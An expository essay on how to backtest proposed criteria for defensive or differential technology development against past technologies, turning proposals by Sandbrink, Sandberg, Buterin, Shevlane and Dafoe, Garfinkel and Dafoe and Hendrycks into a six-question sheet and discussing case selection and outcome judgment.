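# Backtesting Criteria for Defensive Technology on Past Technologies

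## What it means to backtest criteria for defensive technology

Supporters of differential technology development want governments, funders and researchers to speed up technologies that reduce risk and slow those that increase it, so that protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. This strategy requires someone to judge in advance whether a technology will reduce or increase risk. Several authors have proposed criteria for this, which are tests applied before deployment that should show whether a technology will favor defenders.

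Backtesting is one way to find out whether criteria for defensive technology are any good. A tester applies a criterion to a technology with a long history, using only the evidence people had at the time, and compares the verdict with what happened. Public-key cryptography (which lets two strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key), the internet, antibiotics and commercial satellite imagery all have decades of history that can be used to check whether the criteria would have classified them correctly.

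### From banning technologies to ordering them

Favoring defensive technology may be a very old practice. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points to the followers of Mo Zi in China's Warring States era, who taught cities under attack how to defend themselves in the hope of making aggressive war impractical. The modern term, differential technological development, comes from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom argued that if a technology has large commercial potential, somebody will probably build it even if it is banned. He thought an imperfect ban was good enough for some technologies, such as ozone-destroying chemicals. For others, such as destructive nanobots that copy themselves in the natural environment, he warned that a single breach could destroy humanity.

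On Bostrom's account, people can influence the pace at which technologies arrive and potentially their order. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which meant slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". The order matters because a secret is hard to take back once many groups hold it. In biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons. He called a development neutral if it advanced offense and defense equally, unless it came from countries "we identify as responsible", in which case it was an advantage. That exception makes the verdict on a technology depend partly on who is judging it.

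Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines or antibiotics had to come after long-range sea voyages. He writes that if they had come first, they would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World, though this assumes that the sailors would have shared them.

For twenty years the idea circulated mostly within a small community. Then Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, worked it into a general principle for research policy. Announcing the preprint online, Sandbrink and colleagues described it as the first academic article, to their knowledge, that tried to set the principle out comprehensively. They distinguished three kinds of risk-reducing technology, which Sandberg, one of the co-authors, illustrates in his chapter:

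- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. The code locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s are an example.
- Defensive technologies leave the risky thing as it is and reduce the harm, which is how Sandberg classes seat belts and airbags.
- Substitutes deliver the same benefit with less danger, as clean energy does when it replaces fossil fuels.

The peer-reviewed version was retitled *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). In both versions, the approach works only if people can anticipate a technology's impacts and change its timing, and the paper concludes that each is "sometimes viable". A backtest examines whether people can anticipate the impacts.

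### The offense-defense balance

The criteria draw on the offense-defense balance, a concept from the study of war that describes how easy it is to attack compared with defending in a given setting. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones's example that if a state must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a state that invests $1 million in defense, the balance is 3:1. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) uses a similar ratio, dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Any such ratio holds only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors, so one calculated for European armies fighting over land is of little use for thieves and banks. The ratio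 can also change as budgets grow, so an attacker who wins with $3 million against $1 million may not win with $6 million against $2 million. One of the proposed criteria depends on whether the ratio changes in this way.

Critics have complained that the offense-defense balance has no agreed definition and that nobody can measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann replied that the critics exaggerate the difficulty of measurement. The complaint about definitions has held up better. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings the phrase can carry, including the propensity to attack, the extent of damage, and difficulty or inconvenience. It suggests that asking which side the balance favors is probably not very useful, and that the strategic question is whether and how a new technology shifts it. This makes backtesting simpler, because the tester only has to work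 out which way the technology shifted the balance, not whether attackers or defenders had the upper hand in, say, 1976.

When attackers and defenders can both use a tool, it can be hard to tell which side it helps more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of software that detects vulnerabilities in other software. Defenders can use it to patch those vulnerabilities, and attackers can use it to exploit them.

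### Why the verdict has to come early

Most people who would use these criteria control budgets. *Risk-sensitive innovation* lists government and philanthropic research funders, regulators, and companies. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) wrote that funders were already making such decisions in growing numbers, and he worried that some of them might create more problems than they solve. A funder who hopes to change the order in which technologies arrive needs to apply the criteria before they arrive. A grant made after a technology has spread can still pay for repairs, but it can't change the order.

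Unfortunately, people know least about a technology's effects at that early stage, when it is easiest to steer. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then, companies, customers and laws have grown up around the technology, and many of the companies and customers have an interest in keeping it as it is.

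Collingridge recommended keeping several options open and favoring technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, rather than calling for better forecasts. His advice is an alternative to writing criteria. If the criteria did badly in a backtest, his advice would look better, since it requires much less foresight.

The dilemma is less severe than its simplest statement suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that a new technology often carries an old risk. Regulators could predict the effects of smoke from a new industrial process without understanding the process itself, because the pollutants were familiar and their chemistry does not change. According to the article, control has been hard where the mechanism of harm is newly discovered, where the risk depends heavily on how people and institutions respond, and where the technology is a broad,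 loosely defined capability. Judgments about offense and defense seem to be among these hard cases, because attackers respond to a defense by looking for a way around it, and a technology like the internet is a very broad capability.

Individual predictions have a poor record too. Sandberg recounts that when Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, whether his weapon would make war more terrible, Maxim answered, "No, it will make war impossible." In the Soviet Union of the 1960s, Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military value, and military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project. Sandberg asks what hope anyone else has of spotting a military technology if Cold War censors could not.

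Sandberg himself thinks foresight is unreliable but not impossible. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could foresee that it would be far more destructive than conventional weapons, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. He thinks useful foresight is generally easier when the risk follows from a technology's defining features, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. This is plausible, but two striking failures and one success cannot show how often foresight works, or whether a written criterion would beat an expert's hunch. To learn that, someone has to go through past technologies systematically and count the successes and failures.

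### The five steps of a backtest

The term "backtest" comes from finance, where traders test a strategy on past prices before risking money on it. Backtesting criteria for defensive technology has five steps.

1. State the criteria. Turn each one into a question that someone can answer about a past technology, and settle the wording before looking at any history.
2. Choose the cases. Decide on a rule for what gets in, because a tester who picks freely will tend to remember the famous triumphs and the famous disasters.
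3. Judge the outcomes. Using everything known today, give each technology an outcome label, which records whether it helped defenders, attackers or neither. This takes a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of what would probably have happened without the technology or with its later arrival.
4. Reconstruct what was knowable. Pick an assessment date in the past, collect the documents that existed on that date into an evidence file, and answer the questions from the file alone. Hindsight bias, the tendency to find a known outcome more foreseeable than it was, is the main enemy here.
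5. Score. Compare the answers with the outcome labels, count the hits and misses, and check whether a lazy rule such as "always say it helps defenders" would have done just as well.

An invented example shows how the steps fit together. A spray, on sale from 1960, makes any surface glow where a hand has touched it in the past day. The criterion under test is whether wide availability would add more to defenders' abilities than to attackers'. The assessment date is 1959, and the evidence file contains the patent, a report on a police trial of the spray and some locksmiths' trade journals. The tester answers yes, because detectives could use the spray to follow a burglar's path through a house. In the 1980s, keypad locks become common, and thieves use the spray to see which four buttons the owner pressed. Burglary rises well above its level in a similar country that never allowed the spray,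 so the outcome label is "helped attackers" and the criterion's prediction counts as a miss.

How to interpret the miss depends on what the file contains. If one of those trade journals carried an advertisement for a push-button lock in 1958, the evidence was there, and either the tester read it carelessly or the question was too vague to make anyone look for it. A sharper question might fix that. If no document before 1960 mentioned such a lock, rewording the question will not help, because nobody working from that file could have got the answer right except by luck. Testers reconstruct the evidence largely to tell these two kinds of failure apart. A single case also cannot show how reliable the criterion is, and four cases do not fully solve that problem.

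For real technologies, the third step can be as difficult as the fourth. Sandberg lists the internet and encryption among the technologies whose overall effect is unsettled or still deeply contested. In such cases, the tester has no agreed answer to check the criterion against.

### Nielsen's call for historical surveys

Nielsen, a scientist and writer at the Astera Institute, turned to history because he was dissatisfied with the definitions in use. He notes that people often shorten differential technology development to "work on defensive technologies in preference to offensive", which seems straightforward until they try to sort actual examples. In his experience, well-informed people regularly disagree about whether a technology is "obviously" defensive or "obviously" offensive.

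Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield would have protected Americans from long-range missiles, but many analysts objected that a country with a shield has less reason to fear retaliation and so might be more willing to strike first. Some people see geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, as a defense against climate change, but Bostrom warned in 2019 against developing forms of it that would let individuals drastically alter the climate on their own. Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly on the defensive side, but he can still construct a case against them, in which an army vaccinates its own population and then releases the disease.

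Nielsen also found that judgments about which technologies reduce risk change over time. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies especially worth promoting, partly because it could help build defenses against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would list it there now. He wonders how much these judgments follow the public's worries at the time, which were about nanotechnology around 2002 and AI two decades later. Bostrom also listed surveillance as reducing risk, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default.

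His conclusions were cautious and, he said, partial. He recommended regularly re-evaluating whether a line of work counts as differential technology development and getting independent judgments from varied sources. He also asked for deeper surveys of the past to identify technologies with "surprising positive or negative consequences". This comes close to asking for a backtest, but a survey of surprises collects only the cases where expectations failed. Scoring a criterion also requires technologies that turned out much as everyone expected, because a criterion that treated every technology as suspect would flag every surprise and still be no use to a funder.

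No one appears to have published a systematic backtest of these criteria, but this is based on only two search queries, one on the general web and one on a large preprint archive. The search did not cover forum posts or news separately, so it could easily have missed an informal attempt.

The closest precedent found for such a backtest is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), in which senior US Army scientists assessed how well old forecasts had held up. The study counted a technology as having arrived if, by the forecast date, someone in any country had built an actual system and qualified it through tests and demonstrations. It deliberately left out impact, on the grounds that nobody can observe the impact of a military technology until a war of some size breaks out. That was sensible for a study of whether forecasters foresee inventions, but a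 backtest of criteria for defensive technology has to judge impact, because the criteria are predictions about whom an invention will help.

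## The proposed criteria as questions that can be put to a past technology

The published criteria were meant for research funders, scientists deciding what to publish, and governments worried about AI. They were not designed for judging past technologies, such as a drug in 1945 or a cipher in 1976, so someone has to turn each criterion into a yes-or-no question before a tester can apply it.

This reference condenses seven proposals into a six-question sheet. The proposers had no part in its wording, and some would probably object to reducing their work to yes-or-no answers. A yes counts as a point for defenders and a no as a point for attackers. When the evidence from the time can't settle a question, the tester records "no verdict".

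### Reducing harm, and doing it directly

Under the simplest criterion, from Sandbrink and colleagues, the question is whether the new technology lowers the risk from another, as a safety technology, a defensive technology or a substitute. To answer it, a tester needs only to name the hazard and describe how the technology reduces it.

These categories cover only hazards that come from technology, so they would leave out a drug that fights naturally occurring bacteria. Bostrom's 2019 definition of differential technological development, which Nielsen quotes, also includes risks "posed by nature". Question 1 on the sheet follows the broader version: does the technology reduce harm from another technology or hazard?

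A technology can easily qualify for one of the three categories, because the scheme counts the good it does without subtracting the harm it might do elsewhere. Sandberg gives the example of vaccines that spread by themselves through wild animals, which some researchers have proposed as an inexpensive way to protect the populations that harbor a disease. Such a vaccine is plainly defensive, but Sandberg thinks the viruses that carry it from animal to animal pose clear biosecurity risks. Sandbrink and colleagues offer their scheme as one way to generate options, which they say decision-makers should then examine more broadly.

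A technology designed to reduce harm can also take years to do so in practice. Sandberg notes that the US military resented the code locks on nuclear weapons and was slow to install them, and that the codes may have been deliberately set to a row of zeros. A tester working from the engineering documents would have answered yes to question 1 and been right about the mechanism. Only the outcome label would reflect the years in which the locks gave no protection.

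Question 2, whether the benefit is direct, comes from Sandberg's conditions for judging a technology's effects in advance. He thinks people can predict effects fairly well when a protective technology acts directly on the problem, but badly when it works through several steps or is general-purpose. He takes part of this from Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, one of whose rules for technological fixes is that the technology itself must largely embody the link between cause and effect. A water filter meets this rule because it removes the germs that cause the disease. Radio broadcasts about washing hands might prevent just as much illness, but only if people listen, believe the advice and act on it.

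Sarewitz and Nelson's other two rules are that people should be able to assess the fix by fairly uncontroversial measures, and that research should improve an existing technical core. Both are sensible advice for a funder, but the sheet leaves them out. Agreement on how to measure success matters when the tester assigns the outcome label, and an existing technical core affects whether a project will succeed more than whom it will help.

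Directness mostly affects how far a tester should trust a forecast. It is much weaker evidence of whether a technology favors attackers or defenders, since nerve gas is direct too. Question 2 therefore applies only to the benefit found in question 1. Answering no to question 2 is still slight evidence against a defensive advantage, because a protection that depends on several steps gives an attacker several places to interfere.

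Sandberg's examples also show how much the comparison matters. He counts encryption in general as contested but treats quantum-resistant encryption as a clear case of differential technology development. The two judgments are compatible if the tester asks what each technology changed. The original spread of encryption changed who could keep secrets from whom. Fully developed quantum computers should be able to break nearly all current encryption, so quantum-resistant encryption would mostly preserve a protection people already rely on.

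### Protection without a central authority

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for building technologies that shift the balance toward defense, with the further requirement that they not give central authorities more power. The "d" stands for decentralized, democratic, differential and defensive, and "acc" for acceleration.

Buterin illustrates the idea with an imagined pandemic in 2042. A software update lets the devices people carry in their pockets detect the new virus in the air. Buildings already filter their air. Within weeks, any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from openly published instructions. Nobody has to wait for a ministry to decide that the danger is real, and the outbreak ends within two months.

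He gives two reasons for insisting on decentralization. One is that free and decentralized societies do best when defense is easy, because when it is hard, people end up ruled by whoever is strongest. The other is that central authorities often create risk themselves. His examples are the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne, and government funding for research that makes viruses more dangerous, which he thinks may have caused the pandemic. That last claim is disputed, but his general point doesn't depend on it.

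Question 3 on the sheet is whether the technology protects people without a central authority. Answering it requires knowing who makes the technology, who can withhold it, and whether it works for one person if the neighbors don't have it. Buterin calls centralized control a spectrum, and his own scenario includes some of it. The wastewater monitoring that catches two earlier outbreaks requires the cooperation of whoever runs the sewers.

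Of the six questions, question 3 has the loosest connection to whether defenders win. A national air-defense network depends entirely on a central command and can still shoot down bombers. Buterin would reply that such a network leaves citizens unprotected against the people who run it. That is a reasonable worry, but it means question 3 is partly about which defenders matter. A tester who treats a no on question 3 as a prediction that attackers will benefit may be testing a claim Buterin never made.

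### Who gains when everyone can have it

Funders and scientists often have to decide whether to spread or restrict a technology. The best-developed criterion for that decision concerns scientific knowledge. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine whether publishing research will give more help to people who want to misuse it than to people who want to prevent misuse.

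About attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether they would have acquired the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from one another. If so, publication changes little. They also ask whether attackers can understand and apply the research, and how much else they would need. The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply it but not to have discovered it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

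The same considerations apply to defenders, along with three others. Publication might prompt more people to look for a solution. An effective solution might or might not exist. If one exists, getting it to everyone who needs it might be easy or very expensive.

The last two factors do most of the work in their examples:

- **Software flaws.** Programmers can often write a repair within weeks, and automatic updates carry it to users. Publishing the flaw, after a warning to the company that makes the software, often helps defenders.
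- **Master keys.** In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only thorough remedy was to replace the locks, building by building, all over the world.
- **Viruses.** Some are very hard to vaccinate against, as HIV has been, so research on how to make a new one may give defenders little they can use.
- **Uranium enrichment.** If scientists had published the details in the 1960s, countries such as India and Pakistan would have found it easier to destroy each other's cities. A blueprint for a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

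Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about publications and considered only deliberate misuse, not accidents or broader effects such as military instability. Question 4 extends their idea to technologies of any kind: does wide availability add more to defenders' abilities than to attackers'? This seems fair, because devices also spread, and attackers and defenders also differ in how quickly they can use them. But a device can reach people who could never have followed the research behind it, so a much wider range of people may gain from access.

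Evidence for question 4 is harder to find than for the earlier questions. The tester needs to know who the likely attackers were, what they could already do, and whether defenders had a cheap way to respond. Patents won't contain this information, but trade journals, police reports and military assessments might.

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, offer a longer list of factors for AI systems, grouped into six elements: what a system can do, who has access to it, how easily people can adapt it, how it spreads, what safeguards exist, and the social and political setting. The list does not determine whether a technology is defensive, because most of the elements can favor either offense or defense. For example, an openly available model that people can modify freely is useful both for spotting malicious activity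 and for producing it. Corsi and colleagues think a tendency toward offense or defense generally depends on how people develop, deploy and control an AI system rather than being built into it, and that the same system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another.

This view conflicts with the rule that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* for dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. Under the rule, a technology that favors defenders should spread widely, and one that favors attackers and could cause a catastrophe should not. Applying the rule requires knowing which side a technology favors. If Corsi and colleagues are right about technologies in general, and not only about AI, a technology favors one side only in a particular place and period.

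To account for the setting, the tester names the attacker, the defender and the kind of harm before answering any questions, and collects documents about laws and rivalries as well as the technology itself. The verdict then holds only for that setting. For example, a finding that a technology favored banks over thieves doesn't show how it affected dissidents and secret police.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish technologies by how bad the worst misuse would be, which the other proposals mostly don't do. Question 6 is therefore whether misuse would be short of catastrophic. They don't set a number of deaths, but they compare advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technologies and worry about engineered diseases that could be worse than historical pandemics. The sheet sets the threshold at mass death on the scale of a nuclear weapon or an engineered pandemic.

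A yes to question 6 is weak evidence on its own. Lockpicks can't cause a catastrophe, but that doesn't make them defensive. Neither half of the rule, as Hendrycks and colleagues word it, covers a technology that favors attackers and does only moderate harm. The question is useful mainly when the answer is no, which should make a funder cautious even if the other five answers are encouraging.

### When both sides spend more

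Question 5 comes from Garfinkel and Dafoe, who studied what happens to an offense-defense balance when attackers and defenders both increase their investment. In their model of software flaws, a program contains a fixed number of hidden flaws, N. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender effort D, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. As long as neither side has found everything, the expected number of usable flaws is

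A × (N − D) / N

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the attacker's haul rises and then falls.

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so extra searching gives the attacker more to exploit. When both search a lot, the defender has found nearly all the flaws, and the attacker has few left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same pattern from a model of a ground invasion, where an attacker advances through gaps in a thinly held front until the defender has enough troops to hold all of it. They suggest this pattern, in which growing investment favors offense at first and defense later, as a useful baseline for a range of cases.

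They also list conditions that are sufficient to produce it. Fully covering any single point of attack must stop the attack there. Enough spending must allow the defender to cover every point, and at lower spending the attacker must be able to exploit a gap. The attack as a whole must fail if it is stopped at every point, and do real damage if it succeeds at any. For a historical case, the condition to check is usually whether the defender could cover every point. That means finding out how many ways in there were, whether anybody could afford to guard them all, and whether new ones kept appearing. The software model assumes that no new flaws appear during the contest, but programmers add them all the time.

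The baseline is hard to apply to question 5, which is whether defense gains as both sides invest more. If offense gains at first and defense gains later, the answer often depends on how much both sides are spending, and a tester may not know whether a contest in 1976 or 1995 was before or after the peak in offense's advantage. An unqualified yes requires evidence that defenders could get close to full coverage at spending levels people at the time considered realistic.

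Different defenders can also be at different points on the curve. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on cybersecurity for organizations that lag behind the leaders, describes technology firms that are willing to pay heavily for the best defenses. Their customers get some of the benefit, but often run enough home-built software that they need to invest in their own defenses too. An advance in finding flaws could therefore help the large firms and hurt a hospital that uses their products, and a tester who groups them together would average these opposite effects.

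### The six-question sheet

The table defines the three possible answers to each question. "The file" is the evidence file.

| Question | Main source | Yes | No | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does it reduce harm from another technology or hazard? | Sandbrink and colleagues | The file names a hazard and explains how the technology reduces it. | The file describes the expected uses, and none of them reduces a hazard. | The file mentions protection only as a vague hope. |
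| 2. Is that benefit direct? | Sandberg | The technology acts on the hazard itself. | The benefit depends on how other people or institutions respond. | Question 1 did not get a yes, or experts disputed the mechanism. |
| 3. Does it protect people without a central authority? | *d/acc* | A person, household or local institution can get it and use it without one body's permission. | One government or company can withhold the protection or switch it off. | The file leaves open who will control it. |
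| 4. Does wide availability add more to defenders' abilities than to attackers'? | Shevlane and Dafoe | Defenders can turn access into protection more easily than attackers can turn it into harm. | Attackers can turn access into harm more easily. | Both uses appear in the file, and nothing there allows a comparison. |
| 5. Does defense gain as both sides invest more? | Garfinkel and Dafoe | Defenders can afford to cover nearly every way in. | More spending on both sides keeps producing more successful attacks. | The contest could be on either side of the peak. |
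| 6. Is misuse short of catastrophic? | Hendrycks and colleagues | The worst misuse that experts described falls well short of mass death. | Experts described a plausible misuse on that scale. | Nobody in the file considered misuse. |

The last entry in the table prevents the common mistake of counting silence as a yes, which would make every new technology look safe. If no one in 1950 wrote about how criminals might use a device, the device may have been harmless, or people may not have thought of such uses yet.

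A tester who gives "no verdict" whenever a case looks difficult will rarely be wrong, so the results should include the share of "no verdict" cases alongside the hits and misses. The sheet also doesn't specify how much weight each answer should get, and a handful of cases provides little evidence for choosing the weights.

### Where the criteria are too vague to fail

A criterion can be tested only if events could show it to be wrong. The popular short version, "prefer defensive technologies to offensive ones", can't be tested in hard cases because a supporter can decide after the fact what counted as defensive.

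Nielsen's example of nuclear second-strike forces shows how this happens. These are weapons, such as missiles on hidden submarines, that would survive a nuclear attack and let the victim retaliate. One person can call them obviously offensive because they exist to devastate another country, while another can call them obviously defensive because they exist to deter other countries from ever using nuclear weapons. If decades pass without a nuclear war, the second person can claim success, and the first can answer that the world was lucky. Nielsen thinks that whether the weapons are defensive may depend on details such as a country's doctrine on the use of force, its relations with its rival, and how easily it could use the same weapons to strike first.

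The sheet does somewhat better because it breaks the argument into parts. Second-strike forces get a no on question 2 because they work entirely through an opponent's fear, on question 3 because one government controls them, and on question 6. The real dispute is over question 4. Shevlane and Dafoe class knowledge of nuclear weapons as favoring attackers, but add in a footnote that the spread of such weapons can deter attacks by making attackers vulnerable to retaliation. A tester can therefore state the disagreement precisely but can't resolve it from documents.

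The missile shield gives a worse result. It gets a yes on question 1 because it would stop missiles, and on question 2 because shooting down a missile is a very direct form of protection. Question 2 asks only whether the benefit is direct, so it doesn't cover the objection that a shield might encourage its owner to strike first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a related point about defensive uses of AI, that decision-makers have to anticipate new forms of harm as well as the immediate value of the defense.

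Question 4 comes closest to the objection. A shield that only one superpower has might well tempt it to attack, but if both have one, neither gains the same advantage. Ronald Reagan said he would share the technology with the Soviet Union, so a tester answering question 4 in 1985 would have had to judge whether he would do it.

The sheet works well for vaccines. Nielsen describes a scenario in which an army vaccinates its own side before releasing a disease, and adds that withholding a vaccine from a group could itself become a weapon. Both threats depend on some people not having the vaccine. Wide availability removes the advantage, so the answer to question 4 is yes. The remaining concern falls under question 3, where the tester has to find out who can withhold supplies.

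Defenders of the criteria can fairly reply that some technologies are still easy to judge. Nielsen concedes that it is often reasonably clear whether a current technology raises or lowers risk, citing fire-retardant building materials and aircraft safety engineering as clear examples of differential technology development. Sandberg thinks it fairly obvious that solar power is roughly positive and that a new, long-lasting environmental poison is roughly negative. If a funder mostly faces choices like these, criteria that work poorly for missile shields could still be useful.

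This reply defends the category but not the criteria. Nobody needs a written test to see that a new poison is bad, so getting such cases right shows little except that the test isn't broken. Nielsen adds that people introduced the idea to think about the long-run effects of new technologies, where the judgments become complicated. Even the clear cases need care. Asbestos was a popular fire-resistant building material for decades, but its fibers cause cancer. A tester looking only at house fires would have confidently answered yes to questions 1 and 2.

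### Nitze's tests for missile defense

In 1985, Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Reagan, set three conditions that a missile defense had to meet before the United States should deploy it. The system had to work. It also had to be survivable, because a defense that the enemy could easily destroy would invite an attack. Finally, it had to be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding more defense had to be cheaper than adding enough missiles to overcome it. Otherwise the other side would build more missiles.

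Nitze's cost test resembles the cost ratio that Glaser and Kaufmann proposed, but it compares the next dollar spent on each side and bases a decision on the result. Anyone with cost figures could check it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss a simple model of missile defense that makes the arithmetic visible. The target in their case is a single warship, not a country. The defender divides its interceptors evenly among the incoming missiles, and each interceptor has the same chance, P, of destroying the missile it is aimed at. If the attacker fires A missiles, the defender fires D interceptors, and a missile that gets past them hits the ship with probability Q, the expected number of hits is

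Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose that each interceptor works half the time and that every missile that gets through hits the ship. Ten missiles against 20 interceptors produce 2.5 hits on average. If both sides double their forces, to 20 missiles and 40 interceptors, the average rises to five. The answer to question 5 is therefore no. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that real missile defense probably follows the same pattern, because too many interceptors in the sky would get in one another's way.

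To bring the average back down to 2.5 hits against 20 missiles, the defender needs 60 interceptors. That is 40 more interceptors to offset ten more missiles, so the defense passes Nitze's test only if an interceptor costs less than a quarter as much as a missile. If the attacker doubles again to 40 missiles, the defender needs 160 interceptors, which is 100 more to offset 20 more missiles, so an interceptor has to cost less than a fifth as much as a missile.

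A system could therefore pass Nitze's test at one size and fail it at a larger one, and it could pass even if the answer to question 5 is no. The two criteria sound alike but can give different answers, so a tester has to decide which one to test before looking at any history.

Nitze's two conditions could have proved visibly wrong. A system might have met both and still failed to hold off an arms race, or failed the cost condition and still persuaded the Soviet Union to stop building missiles. Neither happened, because the United States never built the shield Reagan proposed. Hendrycks and colleagues write that an impermeable defense proved unfeasible despite significant investment, and that offense remained dominant. This fits what Nitze's skeptical readers expected, but it doesn't fully test his conditions, since no finished system ever had to meet them.

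The tests were precise but narrow. They fit one kind of weapon and one rival, both sides had things to count, and the costs in 1985 were projections for a system that didn't exist. Few technologies have even that much data. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn notes that estimates of what an offensive cyber operation costs vary by a factor of a million. A tester could make Nitze's cost test come out either way by choosing among such estimates.

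## Choosing the test technologies and judging how they turned out

To apply the six-question sheet, a tester needs a set of past technologies and a fair judgment of how each one turned out. Poor choices at either step can determine the result of a backtest before anyone examines the evidence.

### Which technologies get into the test

A person asked to list past technologies from memory will probably name the printing press, penicillin, the atomic bomb and the internet. These are famous because they had large effects, but most grant applications lead to something small or to nothing, so the list is a poor sample of what a research funder sees. Public-key cryptography, the internet, antibiotics and commercial satellite imagery have the same problem because all four became famous and widely used.

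Abandoned technologies are much harder to find than successful ones. Suppose that in 1950 a ministry applied a criterion to ten protective devices and approved all ten. Nine never worked well enough to sell, and the tenth saved thousands of lives. Fifty years later, a tester who looks through museums and popular histories finds only the tenth, so the criterion appears to have a perfect record even though it was right about only one device in ten.

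*No True Scotland*, an essay on which historical cases count as evidence about technology, calls this problem the "wooden stupa effect", a term from Benjamin Breen. In the second century CE, the Kushan built wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall in what is now Peshawar. Almost nothing in Rome or Constantinople was nearly as tall. Lightning repeatedly set the towers on fire, and being wooden, they burned down completely, while much lower stone buildings in Rome still draw tourists.

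The essay is about whole societies and recommends a permissive rule for admitting unfamiliar ones. It warns that anyone who defines a civilization as a society that developed certain technologies will find that every civilization developed them. A tester who admits only technologies "that mattered for security" to a backtest makes the same mistake, because deciding which ones mattered requires knowing the outcome.

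The essay also gives a reason to include older inventions. Historians can isolate an invention's effects more easily when the next one took longer to arrive. An invention from 1750 may have a clearer outcome than one from 1995, though fewer documents may survive to show what people expected of it.

Some test technologies are also related, so correct verdicts on them aren't independent successes. Shops can take card payments over the internet because public-key cryptography lets a browser and a shop agree on a secret key. How much the internet exposed people to theft depended partly on how well encryption worked, and encryption would have had far fewer users without the internet. Classifying both correctly is therefore closer to one success than two. Antibiotics have much less to do with either, so a correct verdict on them adds more evidence.

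### What counts as one technology

"Encryption" can mean a piece of mathematics, a program that protects the files on a laptop, or what criminals do when they scramble a hospital's files and demand a ransom for the key. Question 4 on the sheet is whether wide availability adds more to defenders' abilities than to attackers'. The answer is yes for the laptop program and no for the ransom scheme, but a careful tester may have to record "no verdict" for the mathematics because it supports both. A tester who hasn't decided which of the three to judge can reach any of these answers, and will be tempted to pick the one that matches what happened.

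The criteria are meant to help people decide what to speed up or delay, so the unit should be something that somebody could have sped up or delayed on the assessment date. That is usually a research project for a funder, a paper for a journal editor, and a product for a regulator. Judging a single use rarely makes sense, because nobody could have funded the laptop program while withholding the mathematics from criminals. The tester should write down the unit before answering any questions, then repeat the exercise with one plausible alternative. If the verdict changes, readers need to know that it depends on the choice of unit.

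### Vaynman and Volpe's universe of weapons

*Dual Use Deception*, by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023), is a good model for choosing cases by written rules. They asked why states manage to limit some weapons by treaty and not others. To avoid picking convenient examples, they set out to study every relevant technology, and they had to build their own list because scholars had not agreed on one.

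Their inclusion rule admits every technology that states have used, since roughly the start of the Industrial Revolution in 1760, to arm themselves with distinct weapons or weapon platforms. A platform is a vehicle or delivery system that carries weapons to the target. They then left out four kinds of technology that can be neither:

- **Components**, such as a fuel pump in a rocket or an internal combustion engine.
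- **Enablers and enhancers**, such as electricity, stealth and intelligence sensors, which improve other weapons.
- **Support and logistics**, such as railroads, communications and cryptography.
- **Production**, meaning the machinery and methods used to make weapons.

They also explained why they excluded particular technologies. Bayonets, for example, had little effect on modern military power, so states had little incentive to control them.

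Vaynman and Volpe built their list by comparing existing catalogs of military revolutions, economists' data on how technologies spread, and US government lists of critical technologies. They then checked it against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 to make sure they had not missed any technology that states had limited. The final list has 24 technologies, from air defense to torpedoes, split into 29 episodes because five technologies changed character over time.

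They also did a quick coding of 12 technologies that their rules excluded, including semiconductors and the telegraph, and found that ten had the combination of traits for which their theory predicts that arms control will fail. States had little to gain from limiting most of them and had never seriously considered it, so including them would have given the theory easy successes. A tester of defensive criteria could do the same check on some excluded technologies to see whether including them would raise or lower the score.

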